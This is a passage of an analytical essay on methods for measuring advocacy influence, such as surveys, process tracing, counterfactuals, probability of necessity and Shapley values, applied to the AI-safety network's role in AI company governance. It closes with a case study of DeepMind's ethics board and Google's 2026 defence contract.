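According to Dür, process tracing tends to underestimate influence because an unrecorded conversation leaves a gap in the causal chain. Other methods avoid this problem because they do not trace the chain at all.

One of these is to measure preference attainment by comparing what a group wanted with what it got. Suppose we rate safety policies from 0 to 10 for strictness. The institute wants a 10, and the company moves from 4 to 7. The distance between them has shrunk from 6 to 3, so the institute scores 3. The method works even if all the persuasion was secret, and it can cover many decisions at once. But the institute would also score 3 if a new law had moved the company. Dür therefore expects the method to overestimate influence, though it can underestimate it too. If the institute persuaded the founders before the company existed, the company may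 start at 9 and stay there, and the institute scores zero. It also scores zero if it stopped the company from weakening a policy, because the policy stayed the same.

A variant compares groups in pairs and gives a point to the group whose aim was closer to the outcome. Dür notes that this puts groups with extreme aims at a disadvantage. A group that demands a complete halt to AI development would score below almost every other group, even if its campaign was the reason the company changed its position.

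Another method is to measure attributed influence by asking people who was influential. This takes little time or money, and people can take account of private conversations that left no record. But their answers are opinions, and Dür warns that experts may repeat common beliefs, such as that big companies are powerful. People asked to score a list of groups may also give any group a moderate score to be polite, or because they assume it was listed for a reason.

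In *Measuring the Influence of Education Advocacy*, Whitehurst, Stuit and colleagues (2013) measured this last problem by including an invented group in a survey. They asked 194 legislators and political insiders to rate, from 1 to 7, how much each of seven groups had influenced a 2012 Louisiana law that extended school vouchers to the whole state, and 72 replied. The invented group, which had a plausible name, scored 2.5, and the researchers took this as the zero point. The teachers' union and the school boards' association, which had both opposed the law, scored about 3.1, only about 0.6 above the invented group. The state's main business association scored highest, at about 5.2.

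Answers about the invented group also showed how people form these opinions. Respondents thought that personal contact and political support were the most influential tactics of both the real groups and the invented one. They could not tell the real groups' tactics apart, although the groups said they had specialised. They also gave higher ratings to groups on their own side.

A score above the zero point still does not prove influence. The invented group corrects for respondents' habit of giving every group a moderate score, but not for name recognition, since they had at least heard of the real groups. One real group had changed its name and suspected that legislators did not recognise the new one. All six real groups scored higher than the invented one, yet one local political scientist said that the state had "really just one political actor", the governor, who was not on the list. Whitehurst,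 Stuit and colleagues (2016) later used the survey in North Carolina and Tennessee, in *Measuring and Understanding Education Advocacy*. A review from NEPC, an education policy centre in Colorado, said the results were mostly about how much influence lawmakers and insiders thought the groups had.

The survey would be hard to repeat at an AI company. Perhaps only a dozen people know why the company set up its ethics board, and in a field this small they might notice that one of the organisations was made up. The survey could work better across the industry, for example if it asked safety staff at every large company who influenced their frameworks.

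Contribution analysis is closer to process tracing. *Contribution Analysis in Policy Work*, by Kane, Levine and colleagues, sets out its steps. The evaluator states how the advocacy was supposed to work and what else could explain the result, gathers the existing evidence, and writes up the case that the advocacy contributed. The evaluator then looks for more evidence where the case is weak and revises it. An evaluator who keeps adjusting the explanation to fit the facts will end up with one that fits, even if it is wrong, particularly if the advocates are paying for the evaluation. Bennett and Checkel's remedy is to make every revised explanation predict something that nobody has checked yet. The method also leads to the conclusion that the group "contributed", which could mean almost anything from a small change in wording to the whole policy.

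Choosing cases at random would help with all these methods, since groups prefer to have their successes evaluated. Coffman, in *Week 9*, describes how the charity Oxfam GB picked about eight of its campaigns at random each year and had an outside evaluator trace what each had achieved. This practice seems to be rare. Naeve, Fischer-Mackey and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating advocacy*, looked for impact evaluations that tested a theory of how advocates had changed a policy, and found none. They concluded that any single method is too limited. Dür also recommends combining methods, but points out that nobody has a rule for what to do when their results conflict. For an AI company, a well-sourced chain of events should usually outweigh a survey, because its respondents may never have seen the documents.

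### Can one case show what would have happened?

In 2015 the philosopher Rosa Runhardt raised a more basic objection. An investigator may prove that the memo, the proposal and the vote happened in that order. But the company's records cover only what happened after the institute sent the memo, so they do not show that there would have been no proposal without it. Runhardt's example was a study of the Second Chechen War. The study showed that foreign fighters arrived, training camps followed, and insurgents then turned to tactics such as suicide bombing. It had no evidence of what the insurgents would have done without the camps. Runhardt proposed comparing the war with similar conflicts that foreign fighters had not joined.

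In *Process Tracing and the Problem of Evaluating Causal Relationships Within a Case*, the philosopher Yafeng Wang (2026) replies that sufficiently similar conflicts are hard to find, and that a single case does contain some of the missing evidence. Different causes tend to produce different versions of the same outcome, so the details of the outcome are evidence of its cause.

Wang illustrates this with the sociologist Vesla Weaver's study of the harsh American crime laws of the late 1960s. Weaver argued that conservative politicians who had lost the fight over civil rights took up crime as an issue to regain control over race. The rival explanations were that crime was rising and that voters were angry about protests and riots. Crime had been rising for nearly a decade before lawmakers acted, and they introduced nearly 100 measures against rioting between 1965 and 1969 although property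 crime was growing fastest. The public showed little concern about crime until after the first proposals. Lawmakers also sent federal money for the police through state governments instead of cities, a detail too technical for angry voters to have asked for. The politicians behind the laws were largely the same ones who had defended segregation.

An ethics board has details of this kind too. If staff protests led to the board, we would expect it to appear soon after the protests and to deal with whatever the staff were protesting about, perhaps military contracts. If the institute's advice led to it, we would expect it to appear soon after the memo and to deal with catastrophic risks. But founders who already shared the institute's beliefs would want the same kind of board. Wang's approach, which Wang calls a partial solution, can therefore distinguish the institute's influence from that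 of the staff or the lawyers more easily than it can distinguish influence from selection. To rule out selection, the investigator needs details that a shared belief would not explain, as with Anthropic's trust.

*Concrete Counterfactual Tests for Process Tracing* (2024) keeps Runhardt's idea of causation but makes it easier to apply. The investigator restates each causal claim as a claim about a specific hypothetical change and looks for evidence about that change. For example, "the memo mattered" might become "if the memo had never reached the head of policy, the directors would not have discussed a board in June". A February draft of the agenda that already listed this discussion would be strong evidence against the claim.

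The Bayesian example offers another answer to Runhardt, because it depends on more than one case. The figure of 0.05 for copied wording is a guess about how often companies reuse an institute's text when its advice is not the reason for their board. Only knowledge of other companies could justify it. Process tracing needs comparisons, as Runhardt said, but they can be about one small step, such as how lawyers write charters, so researchers need not find another company just like this one.

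Even a complete record may not show whether the company would have ended up with an ethics board anyway. Wang cites the argument that people with a goal usually try another route when the first one fails. Suppose the records prove that the memo persuaded the chief executive in May, and that the staff had a petition for an ethics board ready to deliver in July. The memo caused the company to create the board, but without the memo the company might still have had one by August.

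## What would have happened without the network

People who argue about what would have happened "without the network" often imagine removing different things, so their conclusions can differ without contradicting each other. Suppose the staff who planned the July petition had learned to worry about AI on a course that the institute ran. The petition might still have led to an ethics board if the institute hadn't written its memo, but if the institute had never existed, there would have been no memo or petition, and perhaps no board.

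### What to take away

A counterfactual is incomplete unless it specifies what is missing and from what date. For Anthropic's trust, there are at least four possibilities.

| Missing part | Example | What might fill the gap |
|---|---|---|
| One act | Tallinn declines to lead the funding round of May 2021 | Another lead investor, a smaller round or a delay |
| One person | Tallinn never takes an interest in AI | Other donors to MIRI, and other early investors in DeepMind and Anthropic |
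| One organisation | Nobody founds Open Philanthropy | Moskovitz and Tuna give their money some other way, and the staff work elsewhere |
| The whole network | From 2000 on, nobody organises or gives money because of catastrophic risk from AI | Hard to say; perhaps different companies |

The case where only the act is missing is the easiest to think about, because the founders, their lawyers and the other investors are all as they were in April 2021, and we only have to work out how the negotiations would have gone. If Tallinn had never taken an interest in AI, we would also have to work out how the 2011 phone call and ten years of donations would have been different.

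If the whole network had never existed, Anthropic might not have existed in 2021 either. Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind, OpenAI's founders were reacting to Google's purchase of DeepMind, and former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic. So it makes little sense to ask whether Anthropic would have had a trust without the network. We could still ask whether the leading AI companies in that world would have had something similar, but the answer would depend on two decades of events that we would have to invent.

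A more manageable version is to suppose that from January 2021 nobody in the network except the founders had funded, advised or worked for Anthropic. The founders would still have held their beliefs, so this version leaves out any earlier influence the network had on them, and anyone who uses it should say so.

### Rules for imagining the rest

Fearon (1991) argued in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science* that researchers who can't run experiments have only two ways to test a claim about causes. They can look for real cases in which the supposed cause was missing, or they can imagine the actual case without it. Because there are so few leading AI companies, researchers studying them will eventually have to use the second method.

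Fearon also wanted researchers to say what would have happened instead. "Why did Anthropic set up a trust?" could mean why it did so rather than have an ordinary board, or rather than put a nonprofit in charge, as OpenAI had. The founders may have wanted a safeguard partly because of the network, but chosen a trust because of the lawyers.

The imagined change must also be compatible with the facts the argument relies on, a condition the philosopher Nelson Goodman called cotenability. In a well-known failure from economic history, Robert Fogel estimated how the American economy would have grown without railways, and supposed that other technologies, including the car, would have developed in their place. Jon Elster objected that anyone with the technology to build cars could also have built railways. It would be a similar mistake to imagine Anthropic without the network but with all the same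 safety researchers, if the network had paid to train many of them.

Fearon thought a critic of a counterfactual has to show that the imagined change would have brought other changes with it, and that those would have affected the outcome. He did not count it as an objection that the change "could not have happened". Side effects like these are more likely with big causes, such as nationalism, than with a single decision.

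The political scientists Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin drew up a fuller set of rules, which Levy (2015) revised and extended in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*. An investigator should clearly state the change, its result and the steps between them, and alter as little history as possible. The steps should follow regularities that also hold in real cases, because otherwise the investigator could invent any result. Levy adds that the investigator should look for later events that might have returned history to its actual course, and test each counterfactual against a competing one.

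The smallest rewrites of history usually have people make a choice they nearly made. If a company's directors approved an ethics board by three votes to two, we need only imagine that one of the three was absent. If they had rejected every alternative because the lawyers thought it unlawful, we would have to imagine different laws or different lawyers. Levy also warns against long chains of events. Even if each of five steps is 80% likely, the chance that all five happen is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

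The claim must also be about what was necessary. Even if a memo was enough to persuade the chief executive, we can't infer what would have happened without it, because something else might have been enough too. Mahoney and Barrenechea conclude in *The logic of counterfactual analysis in case-study explanation* that claims of the form "without X, Y would not have happened" are among the most useful for testing explanations of a single case.

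But something can be necessary for an outcome without explaining it well. Tallinn's money came from Skype, so if Skype had flopped, he could not have led Anthropic's first large funding round. Skype's success is still a poor explanation for the trust. Fearon discusses an older example of this problem, Pascal's remark that history would have been different if Cleopatra's nose had been shorter. One of his solutions is to require that a cause make the outcome more likely than the many others that might have followed. Skype's success did little to make a trust at an AI company more likely than anything else a rich engineer might have paid for.

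### The probability of necessity

Dahl measures power by how much an act changes the probability of a decision. Once both the act and the decision have happened, we want to know the probability that the decision would not have been made without the act. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, call this the probability of necessity.

Let P1 be the chance that a company adopts a policy if it gets the institute's advice, and P0 the chance that it does so without the advice. Under two conditions, the probability of necessity is

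(P1 − P0) / P1

If P1 is 0.8 and P0 is 0.6, the result is (0.8 − 0.6) / 0.8 = 0.25. If 100 companies get the advice, 80 adopt the policy, but 60 of them would have done so anyway, so the advice was necessary for 20 of the 80. The advice increases adoption, but any given company that adopted the policy after getting it would probably have done so without it.

Tian and Pearl note that courts have often held someone responsible for a harm only if their action more than doubled its risk. When the risk more than doubles, the formula gives more than 0.5, or "more probable than not". The institute's advice would fail that test because it raises the chance of adoption by only a third.

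The formula works only if there is no confounding, meaning that without advice, the advised companies would have adopted the policy at the same rate as the unadvised ones. Suppose the institute mostly advises companies whose founders are already worried, and 70% of the companies it advises would have adopted the policy anyway. The correct figure is then (0.8 − 0.7) / 0.8 = 0.125, half the original estimate.

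The other condition is that the advice never prevents adoption. This could easily be false, since a chief executive who dislikes effective altruists might drop a plan because they recommend it. Without this condition, 0.25 is only the minimum. Of the 100 companies, 40 would not have adopted the policy without advice. All 40 could be among the 80 that adopted it with advice, so the maximum is 40 / 80 = 0.5. In that case, the advice also stopped the other 20 companies from adopting it.

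The average effect can be even more misleading. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025) gives an example where a cause raises the chance of an outcome from 0.1 to 0.4 in one group but lowers it from 0.8 to 0.1 in another. If the groups are the same size and equally exposed to the cause, it lowers the overall rate from 45% to 25%. But where the cause and the outcome both occur, the chance that the cause was necessary is at least 60%. Similarly, the network could discourage most companies from having ethics boards and still be the reason that a particular company has one.

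The result also depends on the kind of chance involved. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Watson and Beckers, 2026) studies outcomes that remain partly random even when all their causes are known. If no hidden traits of the companies affect the outcome, then the outcome without the advice is a new random draw, and the probability of necessity is 1 − P0, or 0.4 in our example. But real companies do have hidden traits. A founder who is keen on a policy with advice is probably fairly keen on it without, so 0.4 would overstate the institute's influence.

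Researchers can rarely estimate P0 from company data. Epidemiologists can study thousands of people who never smoked, but there are only a handful of leading AI companies, most have had some contact with the network, and each sets up its first ethics board only once. P0 is therefore usually a guess, and the probability of necessity depends heavily on it. If P1 is 0.8, the probability of necessity is 0.75 when P0 is 0.2, but 0.06 when P0 is 0.75.

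People are also likely to overestimate the chance that an outcome would have happened without the network. Levy cites evidence that people who know how something turned out overestimate how likely it was beforehand. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had not published any safety frameworks before September 2023, but these frameworks are now so common that they may seem to have been inevitable.

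### When removing one cause misleads

If the memo and the petition reach the chief executive on the same morning, and either would have been enough to produce an ethics board, the board is overdetermined. The company would still have set it up if only one of them had arrived, so each seems to have made no difference, but there would have been no board if neither had. The same can happen within the network. If three organisations gave the same advice and any one of them would have been persuasive enough, no single organisation was necessary, but at least one of them was needed. An investigator should therefore estimate what would have happened without each cause and also without all of them.

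In the original story, the memo persuades the chief executive before the staff deliver their petition. Philosophers call this pre-emption, because one cause acts before another can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives a standard example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle had been. Suzy broke the bottle, even though it would have broken without her. The memo corresponds to Suzy's rock and the petition to Billy's.

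The philosopher David Lewis suggested telling such causes apart by imagining a slight change to each. If Suzy had thrown a lighter rock, the bottle would have broken differently, but a lighter rock from Billy would have changed nothing. At the company, we could ask whether the board would have had nine members instead of five if the memo had recommended nine. If so, and if changing the petition would have made no difference, the memo was the cause. We may be able to find out from early drafts of the charter.

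People can be replaceable too. Suppose a company hires someone from an evaluator to write its safety framework, and the runner-up, from another evaluator, would have written nearly the same one. The choice between them made little difference, but the network may have made a large one, because without it the company might have hired someone from a bank's risk department.

A replacement also faces many of the same pressures. Levy describes a study in which Frank Harvey asked whether Al Gore would have invaded Iraq if he had won the American presidency in 2000. Harvey examined Gore's beliefs, his likely advisers, public opinion and the failures of the intelligence agencies, and concluded that Gore probably would have. But individuals do sometimes matter. Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken compared assassination attempts that killed a leader with attempts that failed, because whether an attempt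 succeeds is largely luck. They found that the leader's death affected the chances of war and of changes to a country's institutions.

Events can be replaceable in the same way. Many people thought an attack on an American base at Pleiku in 1965 led the United States to escalate the Vietnam War. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, said Pleikus were "like streetcars", meaning that another would soon come along. If a company was ready to adopt a safety policy as soon as something frightening happened, the incident that prompted it may matter little.

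Sometimes influence affects only timing or wording. In an example by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, rain in December delays a forest fire from January to February. The rain caused the delay, but it would be odd to say that it caused the fire. Suppose a company planned to publish a safety framework in November, and an evaluator's help with the testing made it ready by July. The evaluator gets credit for making the framework ready four months earlier. Those months matter a great deal if the company released a powerful model in September and the framework made it test the model first, but much less if it released nothing until December. If the evaluator only persuaded the company to lower a threshold for dangerous capabilities, the importance of the change depends on whether any model's capabilities fell between the old threshold and the new one.

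### Sharing the credit

Credit is hard to assign when an outcome would have happened without any one of the contributors. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) uses the example of Newton and Leibniz, who invented calculus at about the same time. Either would have done it without the other, so neither made a difference, and the credit adds up to zero. By contrast, when two donors are both essential to a project, each can claim all the credit for it. Sempere prefers the Shapley value, a method from game theory in which the shares always add up to the total.

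Someone's Shapley value is the average amount they add when the participants join one at a time, taken over every possible order. In an invented example, a founder alone would have a 0.6 chance of securing an ethics board, an investor alone would have a 0.4 chance, and both together would have a 0.9 chance. With neither, the chance is zero.

| Order | Founder adds | Investor adds |
|---|---|---|
| Founder first | 0.6 | 0.3 |
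| Investor first | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.35 |

The two shares add up to 0.9, but they don't show whether the company would have had a board without the investor. The investor's probability of necessity is (0.9 − 0.6) / 0.9, or about 0.33, if the formula's conditions hold, so there is about a two-in-three chance that the board would have existed anyway. The investor's Shapley value is different because it gives equal weight to an order in which the investor acts before the founder has joined. That may be a fair way to share credit, but the founder was in fact there. Under Sempere's method, Newton and Leibniz each get half the credit for calculus, although the probability that either was necessary is zero.

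The method can also give credit to people who did none of the work. When three equally good applicants compete for a job, Sempere's calculation gives 75% of the credit for the work to the organisation and about 8% to each applicant, including the two who aren't hired.

The shares also depend on how we count the participants. If a company and the network are both essential to a board, each gets half the credit. If we count the network as three organisations, all essential, each of the four gets a quarter and the network's total rises to three-quarters. Sempere found the same problem in an example about vaccination in India. A charity's reminders led to 500,000 more vaccinations, and its share was 250,000 when the government counted as one participant but about 45,000 when it counted as ten agencies. Someone who wants the network to look powerful, or harmless, can choose the count that suits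 them.

Calculating a Shapley value requires more guesses than calculating a probability of necessity. With ten participants there are 1,024 possible combinations, and we would need to know the chance of a board under each. I doubt anyone could estimate more than a few of these for an AI company.

### Where a baseline might come from

The best evidence of what a company would have done without the network is often a plan the company made before it had any contact with the network. A founder's notes, an early term sheet or an internal proposal may show that the company already intended to have a board, or that nobody had thought of one. Companies abandon many of their plans, so it would help to know how many of the company's other proposals from the same year became policy.

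We can roughly estimate P0 from similar companies that had little contact with the network, but these are hard to find. Companies in other fields provide some evidence. Axon set up an ethics board for its policing technology and Meta set up one for online content, so technology companies do create such bodies for reasons other than catastrophic risk from AI. But two examples don't show how common these boards are. To estimate that, we would also need to count the companies that considered a board and decided against it.

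The reasons competitors gave for acting are also useful evidence. If a competitor without ties to the network published a safety framework because large customers demanded it, the same customers would probably have pressured this company too. But if the competitor acted only because this company had already published a framework, its decision is not evidence of what would have happened without the network.

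Forecasts are the only one of these sources that people can create on purpose. Levy observes that "today's predictions of the future are tomorrow's historical counterfactuals". Before a campaign begins, a funder could ask several forecasters how likely a company is to adopt a policy within a year, with and without the campaign. Writing the answers down keeps hindsight from changing them. The funder can check only one of the two forecasts, since the campaign either happens or doesn't, so the forecasters would have to show their skill over many campaigns, including some that funders cancelled. They would also need to know what other groups were planning, or they might mistake another group's campaign for part of the background.

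Without such a baseline, advocates are often as unsure as everyone else whether they made a difference. One group publicly campaigned for the World Health Organization to approve the malaria vaccine R21 faster, and encouraged journalists to ask about the delay. The group expected approval in January at the earliest, but it came a few days before Christmas. The group's head later wrote that they did not know whether the campaign had sped it up.

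The same campaigner was more confident about earlier work on reimbursing kidney donors, having seen some of the government's text before it was published. People with that kind of access can still be wrong, because officials like to flatter the groups they deal with and may have been about to act anyway. Another advocate recommends giving each proposal a distinctive name, so that it is easy to recognise if adopted. The name would show where a company got the idea, but not whether the company would have found a similar idea elsewhere.

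## DeepMind's ethics board, 2013 to 2019

When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board. Outsiders could find out almost nothing about what the board did until March 2026, when Sebastian Mallaby published *The Infinity Machine*, a history of DeepMind that draws on interviews with its chief executive, Demis Hassabis. From the book, we know roughly who asked for the board, how often it met and why the founders failed to replace it with something stronger.

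### Where the founders found their money

Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. They wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a program that could do intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Peter Thiel was one of the few investors who took the idea seriously at the time. According to Hodson's March 2019 article, *DeepMind and Google*, Hassabis spent a year trying to get an invitation to the Singularity Summit, a conference that Thiel funded. He gave a talk there in August 2010, but he really wanted a minute with Thiel.

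Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, seems to have made the introduction to Thiel. According to Millicosm's *Book Review*, which summarises Mallaby, Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky at the summit, and Yudkowsky introduced them both to Thiel. LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people, also places the first meeting with Thiel at Yudkowsky's conference. Thiel then supplied £1.4 million of the first £2 million that DeepMind raised.

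Jaan Tallinn invested later. He had been sceptical about the danger of AI until March 2009, when he talked to Yudkowsky for four hours, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* (2023). Tallinn has written that his fund missed DeepMind's first round, joined the second and third, and ended up with about 1% of the company. That stake was worth about $6 million at the $600 million sale price Hodson gives.

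Elon Musk invested $5 million in DeepMind. *The control key* (2023), an article in Time, describes a conversation in the canteen of Musk's rocket factory. Musk explained that people on Mars might survive a catastrophe on Earth, and Hassabis told him to add AI to his list of catastrophes. Musk thought about it for almost a minute, and invested so that he could keep an eye on DeepMind. If Hassabis remembers the conversation correctly, Musk got his worry about AI from DeepMind, although on a map of ties the investment would look like a worried billionaire buying influence over an AI company.

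### A sale with conditions

By 2013 DeepMind was looking for a buyer. Mallaby attributes this to a shortage of money. Thiel had stopped investing by late 2012 because he found the company too expensive and too mainstream, and Hassabis disliked fundraising. Hodson, however, writes that DeepMind had plenty of cash and could have paid for its research by designing games. The disagreement matters because founders who don't have to sell can ask for more from a buyer.

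DeepMind had a choice of buyers. Facebook offered more than Google, but after talking to Mark Zuckerberg, Hassabis decided that Zuckerberg did not see why AI was more important than virtual reality or 3D printing. Musk also tried to buy the company in early 2014.

DeepMind's founders asked Google for a board to oversee their technology, and in Mallaby's account Suleyman was the keenest to press for it. Suleyman has worried about a wide range of harms from AI, including mass job losses that would wreck governments' tax revenues, so he could have wanted a board even if he didn't believe AI might cause human extinction.

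A person familiar with the deal told Hodson that Google and DeepMind signed the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which senior barristers in London had drawn up. The agreement reportedly gave an Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever DeepMind created it, and prevented Google from unilaterally taking over DeepMind's intellectual property. Another source said that all three founders sat on the board. Hodson's sources were mostly anonymous, and nobody has published the agreement.

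The promise of a board may have influenced DeepMind's decision to sell to Google, though it is unclear how much. Tallinn told The Guardian three years after the sale that Google's offer was not the best financially, and that DeepMind accepted it partly because Google promised "a neutral ethics and safety board". But he prefaced this by saying that he "wasn't privy to the details of the negotiations", and he probably knew little about the terms, since a board that included all three founders was hardly neutral. Mallaby thinks Hassabis chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power.

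### One meeting at SpaceX

Google and DeepMind did not announce the board, and the public learned of it through a leak. Later in 2014, 9to5Google's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis is setting up an ethics board inside Google* reported Hassabis's plans, based on a magazine profile. According to Mallaby, the board met once, in August 2015, at Musk's company SpaceX.

The guests included Musk and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn. Four months later, both helped to launch OpenAI. Mallaby writes that Hassabis was angry because he had invited them in good faith and they had listened to DeepMind's plans before starting a competitor. The meeting may have made little difference to OpenAI's founding, since Musk was still bitter that DeepMind had rejected his bid. But if the meeting affected the governance of AI at all, it most likely did so by helping to bring about OpenAI, an outcome that nobody in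 the network or at DeepMind had intended.

In January 2016 a Guardian reporter asked Hassabis whether he would say anything publicly about the board. "We have convened our ethics board, that's progressing very well," he replied, adding that for now its purpose was to educate its members. A year later a spokesperson was still saying that outside experts needed time to get up to speed. Both statements made the board sound active, but if Mallaby is right, it had already held its only meeting when Hassabis spoke. This is a good reason not to judge what a secret body does by what its company says about it.

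DeepMind did create an oversight body for its health division, the Independent Review Panel, which met regularly from June 2016. Its members, who included the editor of The Lancet, were unpaid and free to criticise DeepMind publicly. The University of Cambridge's *A New model for oversight of technology companies?*, written by someone who worked with the division, explains that DeepMind knew its move into healthcare would attract attention and criticism. That is a sufficient motive for creating a panel, and it is unrelated to the AI-risk network.

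Mike Bracken left the panel in December 2017 because he thought it was closer to window-dressing than oversight, according to people who spoke to Hodson. He had asked Suleyman to give members the powers of non-executive directors, and Suleyman had scoffed. DeepMind said it had "no recollection" of this, and the panel's head, Julian Huppert, argued that the freedom to speak openly was more radical than the powers Bracken wanted. If the story is true, Suleyman, the founder who had pressed Google hardest for a board, was less keen on strong oversight when it applied to him.

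DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice before announcing in November 2018 that Google would absorb its health division. Suleyman had promised in 2016 that patient data would never be "linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services". DeepMind said that contracts would move to Google only if the hospitals agreed, and that the change did not mean Google could use the data in other products.

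### Nine seats and a billion dollars

After the SpaceX meeting, the founders tried to negotiate a stronger arrangement with Alphabet, by then Google's parent company. Mallaby describes a proposed board of nine, with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. If decisions required a simple majority and each company's members voted together, either company would have needed at least two independents to outvote the other. The right to choose the independents would therefore have mattered more than any single seat, much as with the designated seat at Anthropic.

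In January 2017, Hoffman pledged $1 billion to support the founders' plan. He made the pledge at Asilomar in California, during a conference of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tallinn had co-founded. The institute's *Participants & Attendees* (2017) also lists Sam Altman and Dario Amodei.

Hoffman's pledge of a billion dollars made a threat to leave more believable, but the threat was still weak. The money would have covered DeepMind's costs for a little over two years, even if they had stopped growing. Hodson reports that the company lost £282 million in 2017, even after billing other Alphabet companies £54 million for its services. Without that income, it would have needed about £336 million a year, or roughly $430 million at the time. Alphabet also owned DeepMind, so the founders could have taken their colleagues with them but not the company.

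The talks failed. When Hodson wrote in 2019, the founders were nearing the date when they could leave with the money they had earned from the sale. A source close to DeepMind suggested that Alphabet had pushed that date back by two years.

Hassabis came to see the negotiations as futile. He decided to "take the energy that was going into the trustless negotiation" and use it to build trust instead. "Safety isn't about governance structures," he has said. He may be right, but he reached this view after losing the argument to the company he still works for. He also still supports some formal oversight. In 2026 he proposed a standards body within the American government that would test the most advanced models.

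### The Pentagon contract of 2026

A dispute in 2026 showed that little of the original arrangement was left. Google's 2018 AI principles had ruled out weapons and surveillance. Google dropped those exclusions in 2025, in a post that Hassabis co-wrote, and in 2026 signed a contract that allowed the Defense Department to use its models for any lawful purpose.

Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, had spent months trying to prevent this. More than 250 employees signed his petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. Turner proposed that Dean lead a review body. He finally wrote to Hassabis, who told him to send the proposal to two senior policy staff. According to Turner, they did nothing with it before Google signed. Turner resigned. Hassabis maintained that "nothing's changed about our principles".

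Critics say the contract broke the terms on which the founders had sold DeepMind. Outsiders can't check this without the text of the agreement. Hodson describes the Ethics Board as having power over AGI, so it might have had no say over a contract for the models Google had in 2026. But if DeepMind had had a working board with a say over military use, Turner would have taken his complaint to it instead of proposing a new one.

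The episode is also a fairly clear example of soft influence failing. Turner had hundreds of supporters and access to senior people, and he could point to pledges Dean and Hassabis had signed in 2018 not to help develop autonomous weapons. By Turner's account, none of this stopped the contract. It may have delayed the signing or changed some wording, but no one could tell without seeing the drafts.

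### What the evidence can separate

People in the network may have advised the founders to ask for an ethics board during the sale, or the network may have shaped Legg's thinking years earlier. The founders may also have become worried without its help, or wanted a board because it was a respectable way to keep control of their company. More than one of these explanations may be true, and most of the familiar evidence fits all of them.

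Legg won a $10,000 Canadian Singularity Institute prize after completing his doctorate, according to an October 2009 notice for one of his talks on the blog dw2 (2009). He had chosen to write his thesis, "Machine super intelligence", before he won the prize. An institute concerned with that subject would naturally give a prize to someone who had already written about it, whether or not it had influenced him. The notice also mentions a grant from the Swiss National Science Foundation, which nobody has accused of steering DeepMind, so funding alone does not show influence.

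The introduction to Thiel is much better evidence of influence, but on a different outcome, since it may have helped DeepMind to exist. It is weak evidence of influence on the ethics board, because Thiel had no obvious wish for one. In a talk at the 2009 summit, he said his greatest fear was that the Singularity would take too long to arrive.

Tallinn invested in the hope of steering companies towards safety. "I want to displace money that doesn't care," he told Semafor. This is evidence that he tried to influence them, but his 1% of DeepMind displaced very little money, and he thinks his strategy failed. When he invested in Anthropic, he argued for Luke Muehlhauser to join its board. There is no record of him doing anything similar at DeepMind. If he had proposed the ethics board, we would expect him to know how the negotiations went, so his denial is evidence that he didn't propose it.

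Semafor, however, calls Tallinn a former member of DeepMind's board of directors. Directors usually have to approve a sale, so it would be unusual for a director to know none of the details. He may have left the board before the sale, or he may have known the outcome without following the bargaining. Britain's public register of companies should show when he served.

The reported talks with the Future of Humanity Institute are more promising, since they would have given the founders advice about safety. Soon after the sale, a forum commenter wrote that the institute had spoken to DeepMind about safety standards "a while back", but gave no date and didn't describe the advice. In Van Evera's terms, the claim that the network influenced the board passes only a loose hoop test here. Nick Bostrom, who led the institute, later told The Guardian that he did not know what setting up the board had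 involved inside Alphabet. He therefore probably had little to do with the board after the sale, though he could have advised DeepMind before it.

The same commenter said from memory that DeepMind had been considering an ethics board before Google bought it. If that is correct, Google did not invent the idea, and nobody can have introduced it during the final negotiations. The founders could still have got it from the network earlier.

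There is good evidence that Legg was worried about AI before the sale. Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*, reported on the talk he gave that October, which ended with an alarming scenario for the early 2020s. In answers to emailed questions in 2011, he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", just ahead of an engineered pathogen, and guessed that the chance of human extinction within a year or so of human-level AI was "maybe 5%, maybe 50%". These statements count strongly against the theory that somebody persuaded him to care about safety in 2013. But he had moved in the network's circles since at least 2009, and Bayesian Investor's *Quantifying Artificial Intelligence* (2010) lists him as a speaker at the 2010 summit. The statements can't show whether those circles made him worried or he joined them because he was already worried.

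One of Legg's answers is slight evidence that he didn't take his views from MIRI. The questioner asked whether researchers should work out how to make AI provably friendly before trying to build it, which was close to MIRI's position. Legg called this a "chicken and egg issue", because an abstract analysis of something nobody understood would be "very shaky". Someone who had taken his views from MIRI would probably have been more sympathetic, though Legg may have accepted its warning and rejected its remedy, as many people have.

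Hassabis also told Fortune (2026), in an interview that touched on the ethics of AI, "We planned for success even back in 2010." This is weak evidence of what he thought at the time, because he was speaking sixteen years later and has an interest in appearing farsighted.

Suleyman's role is stronger evidence against the network's influence than any of this. He led the demand for a board, and he seems to have had the fewest ties to the network of any founder before the sale. If the network's influence on Legg had been the main cause of the board, we would expect Legg to have led that demand.

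The founders' own seats on the board are evidence that they also wanted to keep Google from taking over. Founders with that aim would have insisted on sitting on the board and added a clause about intellectual property, while founders who cared only about safety might have left themselves off a body that would judge their work. The later proposal, which gave DeepMind three seats, fits the same pattern. Hassabis may have sincerely believed that his own control was the best safeguard available, in which case the two motives would be hard to tell apart even if we had every email.

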